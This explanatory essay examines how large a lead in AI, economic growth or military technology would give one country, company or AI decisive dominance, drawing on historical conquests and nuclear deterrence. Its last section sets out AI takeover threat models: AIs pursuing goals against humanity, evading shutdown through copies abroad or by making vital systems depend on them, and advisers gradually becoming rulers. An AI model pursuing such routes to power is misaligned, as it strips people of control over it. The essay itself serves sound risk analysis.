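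Only the ratio T/d matters, so if progress becomes ten times as fast, a tenth of the lead has the same effect. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses this idea to argue that even gradual AI progress could let one project dominate. Kokotajlo started from Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world at several points in the past 300 years. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 Elo points stronger than the entire world of 1910, which means odds of ten to one in Germany's favor. If 30 years was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times as fast.

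In the comparison, Germany goes back in time with its factories, fuel and trained soldiers. But a lead in AI research begins as software and knowledge, so its owner would still have to build the weapons.

Kokotajlo later described a different flaw in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, writing that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company has 30 secret ideas and its rival discovers ten a year, the company is three years ahead. If AI then lets everyone discover 100 ideas a year, the rival needs less than four months to find the same 30, and the company would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. Faster progress therefore makes a short lead more valuable, but it also tends to shorten the lead.

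The leader's head start shrinks less if companies keep their discoveries secret. If two companies make all their own discoveries and hide them, they are like identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration reaches both companies at the same time, so the gap in time shrinks. Kokotajlo still thought that one corporation could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research when the acceleration began.

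Copying may not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. If copying an AI project also took four years while research ran at ten times its old pace, the leader would be ahead by the equivalent of 40 years of research at the old pace. If copying sped up tenfold too, the follower would be less than five months behind. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still work at their usual pace.

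Aschenbrenner expects an even shorter lead to be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. He imagines automated researchers making a decade of progress in a year or less. A six-month lead would then equal at least five years of progress at the old pace. At the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic, the same lead would equal one year. He also describes how the lead might vanish, in a scenario where China has just stolen the leading model partway through the acceleration and is "right on our heels".

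### Outgrowing everyone else

A country or an AI could also become dominant without fighting, if its economy grew until everyone else's was insignificant. Suppose an economy run by AI starts at 1% of the size of the rest of the world's and doubles every year, while the rest doubles every 20 years. To draw level, it needs

years = log₂(rest / AI economy) / (1/a − 1/b)

where a and b are the doubling times of the AI economy and the rest. Here that is 6.64/0.95, or about seven years. Seven years later, the AI economy would be a hundred times as large as the rest.

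| AI economy's starting size | Doubling time of the rest | Years to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the rest | 20 years | 7 |
| 0.01% of the rest | 20 years | 14 |
| 1% of the rest | 2 years | 13 |
| 1% of the rest | 1 year | Never |

With the same advantage in growth rate, an AI economy that starts a hundred times smaller than its rivals takes only twice as long to catch up as one that starts ten times smaller. Whether the rivals can adopt the same technology matters far more, because if they grow equally fast, the AI economy never catches up.

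In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a case in which growth itself speeds up, because AI and robots let a country turn its output into more workers. He uses the formula

output after t years = Y/(1 − k × Y × t)

where Y is the starting output and k is a constant. The larger economy grows faster. If two countries start at 60 and 40 units and k is 0.001, they initially grow by about 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years they produce 600 and 100 units, so the larger country's share has risen from 60% to 86%. The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so physical limits would have to stop the growth earlier.

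The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries would outgrow it if they traded among themselves. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else alone. Davidson finds it plausible that a country could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A quarter share can't rise eightfold, but the ratio of US output to everyone else's could go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

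No country can make everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, American firms could not print advanced chips. Davidson thinks a country could accept a temporary loss of output, or gradually reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, because a few slow months matter little if its economy will soon double every year.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. Foreign engineers can take apart a robot they have bought, and foreign companies can train models on an American model's answers. American companies would also compete to sell their AI's advice to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the first advanced robots in Germany. For a country to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably do it, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.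 He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies outgrowing authoritarian countries by extending today's controls on chip exports.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects less copying, because once AIs do all the research, no human employee will know any secrets to leak. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone with a long enough head start ("Years definitely, months maybe"), unless others attacked it or imposed an extremely strong trade embargo.

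For a single company, the main difficulty is building machines fast enough. Davidson imagines a company that controls the best AI and owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. The company would have to double these assets nine times to overtake the rest of the world. If its rivals need nine months to develop equally good AI, it must double them every month. Davidson had estimated that each doubling would take about a year, so the company would need nine years. He later judged faster doubling more plausible, because the company's AI might first have improved itself far beyond human level.

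A country could make a temporary lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so if a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, it would remain dominant even after everyone else had caught up in technology.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

An economy that keeps growing faster than the rest of the world eventually becomes stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo argues in *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that conquerors have often succeeded with a much smaller advantage.

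Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and by 1521 he had overthrown an Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, set out to control the ports of the Indian Ocean, then the centre of world trade. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 but failed to take Aden in 1513.

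Kokotajlo attributes these victories to technology that was better, but not overwhelmingly so, and to strategic and diplomatic cunning. Some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did. The invaders also had more experience with such encounters than the people they attacked, and Pizarro could copy what had worked for Cortés. Kokotajlo infers that an AI might take over with ordinary technology if it had a similar advantage in planning and persuasion.

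The most common objection is that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, apparently with the soldiers whom the Spanish governor had sent to arrest Cortés. It killed the new Aztec emperor within months, and an epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the Incas when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, that a large Aztec army still defended the capital, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He thinks disease helped the invaders mainly by creating disorder. Still, nobody can say how the invaders of Mexico and Peru would have done against healthy and united empires.

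Local allies weaken the comparison more. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. It would be almost as accurate to say that the Aztecs' subjects and enemies overthrew them with Spanish help. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo accepts that allies were important and explains conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory persuades more people to obey the winner, who can then use them in the next battle. A commenter there added that the Spanish mostly left local rulers and systems of tribute in place, and took much longer to gain direct control.

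Kokotajlo also responded to the charge that he had picked only successes. He says he started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that similar cases would exist, and found Afonso after a quick search. He acknowledges that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered the Americas until they starved. A larger failure came in 1578, when a Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese invasion force at Alcácer Quibir and killed Portugal's king. The conquests show that a small force can defeat a much larger society, but three successes are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

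### The First Opium War

By the nineteenth century, gaps in military technology were much wider. In the First Opium War (1839–1842), Britain sent roughly 20,000 soldiers and sailors against China, which had about 400 million people and a much larger economy. The iron steam warship Nemesis could tow sailing ships up rivers and fight in shallow water regardless of the wind. In 1842 the British captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, and cut off grain shipments to Beijing. China then ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars.

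Britain won this war without needing a coalition of local armies, and disease did not decide the outcome. But Britain did not come to rule China, and the Qing dynasty survived until 1912. A lead large enough to win every important battle may still be too small for the winner to govern the loser.

The loser may also catch up. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. Japan then imported Western machines, officers and teachers, and in 1905 it defeated Russia, one of the powers it had feared.

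The two sides in all these wars were equally intelligent and differed in technology, organization and experience, so we can't infer from the wars how large a lead greater intelligence would produce. Cortés and the British arrived with better technology or organization than their opponents, whereas an AI would first have to use its intelligence to gain such an advantage over people.

Equal intelligence also meant that the losers could learn. The Inca ruler Manco, who rebelled in 1536, rode a captured horse into battle, and his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. If an AI's methods were too complicated for people to understand, they might be unable to adapt like this, and a lead of the same size would last longer. But an AI would run on computers in the territory of the people it was trying to defeat, whereas neither the Aztecs nor the Chinese could reach their enemies'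 home countries.

### Rivals who stay close behind

Even very rapid progress might leave the leader only slightly ahead at any given time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises the assumption that AI will reach some level at which it defeats every AI of the level below. An AI at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 without having a decisive advantage over one at level 29. If each level added 50 Elo points in some kind of conflict, an AI one level ahead would win about 57% of the time, and one 15 levels ahead almost 99%. To win reliably, a leader would then need to gain many levels that its rivals failed to match.

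Rivals can match the leader by training their own models on its model's answers, a method called distillation, or by stealing the trained model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can stop the best-funded government operations, and they put AI companies at about level two or three. A rival that can't steal the model might sabotage the leader's data center.

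*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The tests may account for part of this narrowing, because two models that both score close to 100% can't have very different scores. But the best Chinese models with downloadable weights are still some months behind in late 2026, so no American company has built a lead of several years.

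A country that steals a model still needs computers to run it. Since 2022, China has received only about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, so if it stole the best American model, it could run about a seventh as many copies. Weapons also take time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. A country with slightly worse AI and far more drone factories might therefore win.

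### Nuclear deterrence

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability and also removed the other side's ability to retaliate. Rivals could keep pace with gradual gains. A country can still threaten to destroy its enemy's cities even if it has fallen behind in every other technology. The paper points out that the United States might win a full-scale war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so.

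This makes the required lead very large. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea with nuclear missiles, and an attacker can find and destroy each with probability p. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is

p^10

If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, at least one survives about 40% of the time. At 99% per submarine, the risk is still about 10%, and reducing it to 1% would require 99.9%. A single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The attacker's best hope would be to disable all ten at once, for example by blocking every launch order.

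Less than complete success could still make war more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable victory must be before a first strike is worthwhile:

required value = (I + (1 − π) × D)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the loss from attacking at all. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, the required value is about 122 when π is 90% and about 20 when π is 99%. A government that thought AI had raised its chances from 90% to 99% would have far more reason to strike, though it would still risk its own cities.

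*Strategic Preemption* argues that a race to build AI lacks this restraint because the loser can't strike back. That follows only if the AI immediately gives the winner complete domination, because the loser still has its missiles until someone disables them.

Governments might struggle to repair a weakness that AI had found. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first submarine in a new American class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. An attacker that needed new sensors across the oceans would face similar delays, but one that only needed to break into computers would not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy's secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. A government that feared this might automate its retaliation, as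 the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Automation would make the threat of retaliation more believable, but it would also make an accidental launch more likely.

Rivals may also act before the lead becomes decisive. Katzke and Futerman think a country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centers and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that governments could accept some risk of nuclear war to protect their sovereignty. Rivals would have more reason to stop a project if they expected it to produce a larger advantage, so the leader might need to keep the project secret or finish it before others understood what it was doing.

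### One AI against others, and AI against people

Most of these arguments concern a country or company whose AI obeys it and whose rivals also have AI. Only some apply if AIs pursue their own goals against humanity.

Small steps between successive AIs do little to protect people. An AI at level 30 may have no decisive advantage over one at level 29, but people who work without AI don't move up a level with each new model, so their distance from the leading AI is the sum of all the steps. A second AI nearly as capable as the leader helps people only if it works for them, and a stolen copy of a model with harmful goals would not.

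Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country has a decisive advantage only while it controls its AI, and that a very rapid acceleration makes losing control more likely. This risk is a reason to doubt that any government would win a race for such an advantage, but it would not hinder an AI that seeks power for itself.

Nuclear deterrence is also harder to apply to an AI, which has no cities to lose. The obvious threat is to cut its power, which doesn't require missiles. That threat is weaker if the AI has copies in hostile countries, or if hospitals, banks and food supplies depend on the same computers.

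People could tax, regulate or shut down an AI-run economy during the years it would take to outgrow the human economy. If people owned the AI-run economy, its growth would make them richer. They would lose power only if ownership stopped giving them control, for instance because competition had led them to leave every important decision to AI.

Rivalry between stronger powers has only sometimes protected weaker ones. Cortés fought other Spaniards in the middle of his campaign and still won. After Britain defeated China, the United States and France obtained treaties in 1844 similar to Britain's. But Siam stayed independent partly because Britain and France both found it useful as a buffer. People might likewise keep some power if rival AIs preferred that to letting each other have it, though people would then depend on a balance between the AIs that they did not control.

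An AI that recruited people would need the smallest lead, because it could use power that people already had. Kokotajlo suggests imagining that people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and that the advisers then gradually become the real rulers. The East India Company gained power in Bengal in much this way. In 1757 its officer Robert Clive, with about 3,000 soldiers, defeated an army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey after persuading one of the opposing commanders, Mir Jafar, to hold back his troops. The Company made Mir Jafar ruler, replaced him when he resisted its demands, and by 1765 was collecting Bengal's taxes itself.
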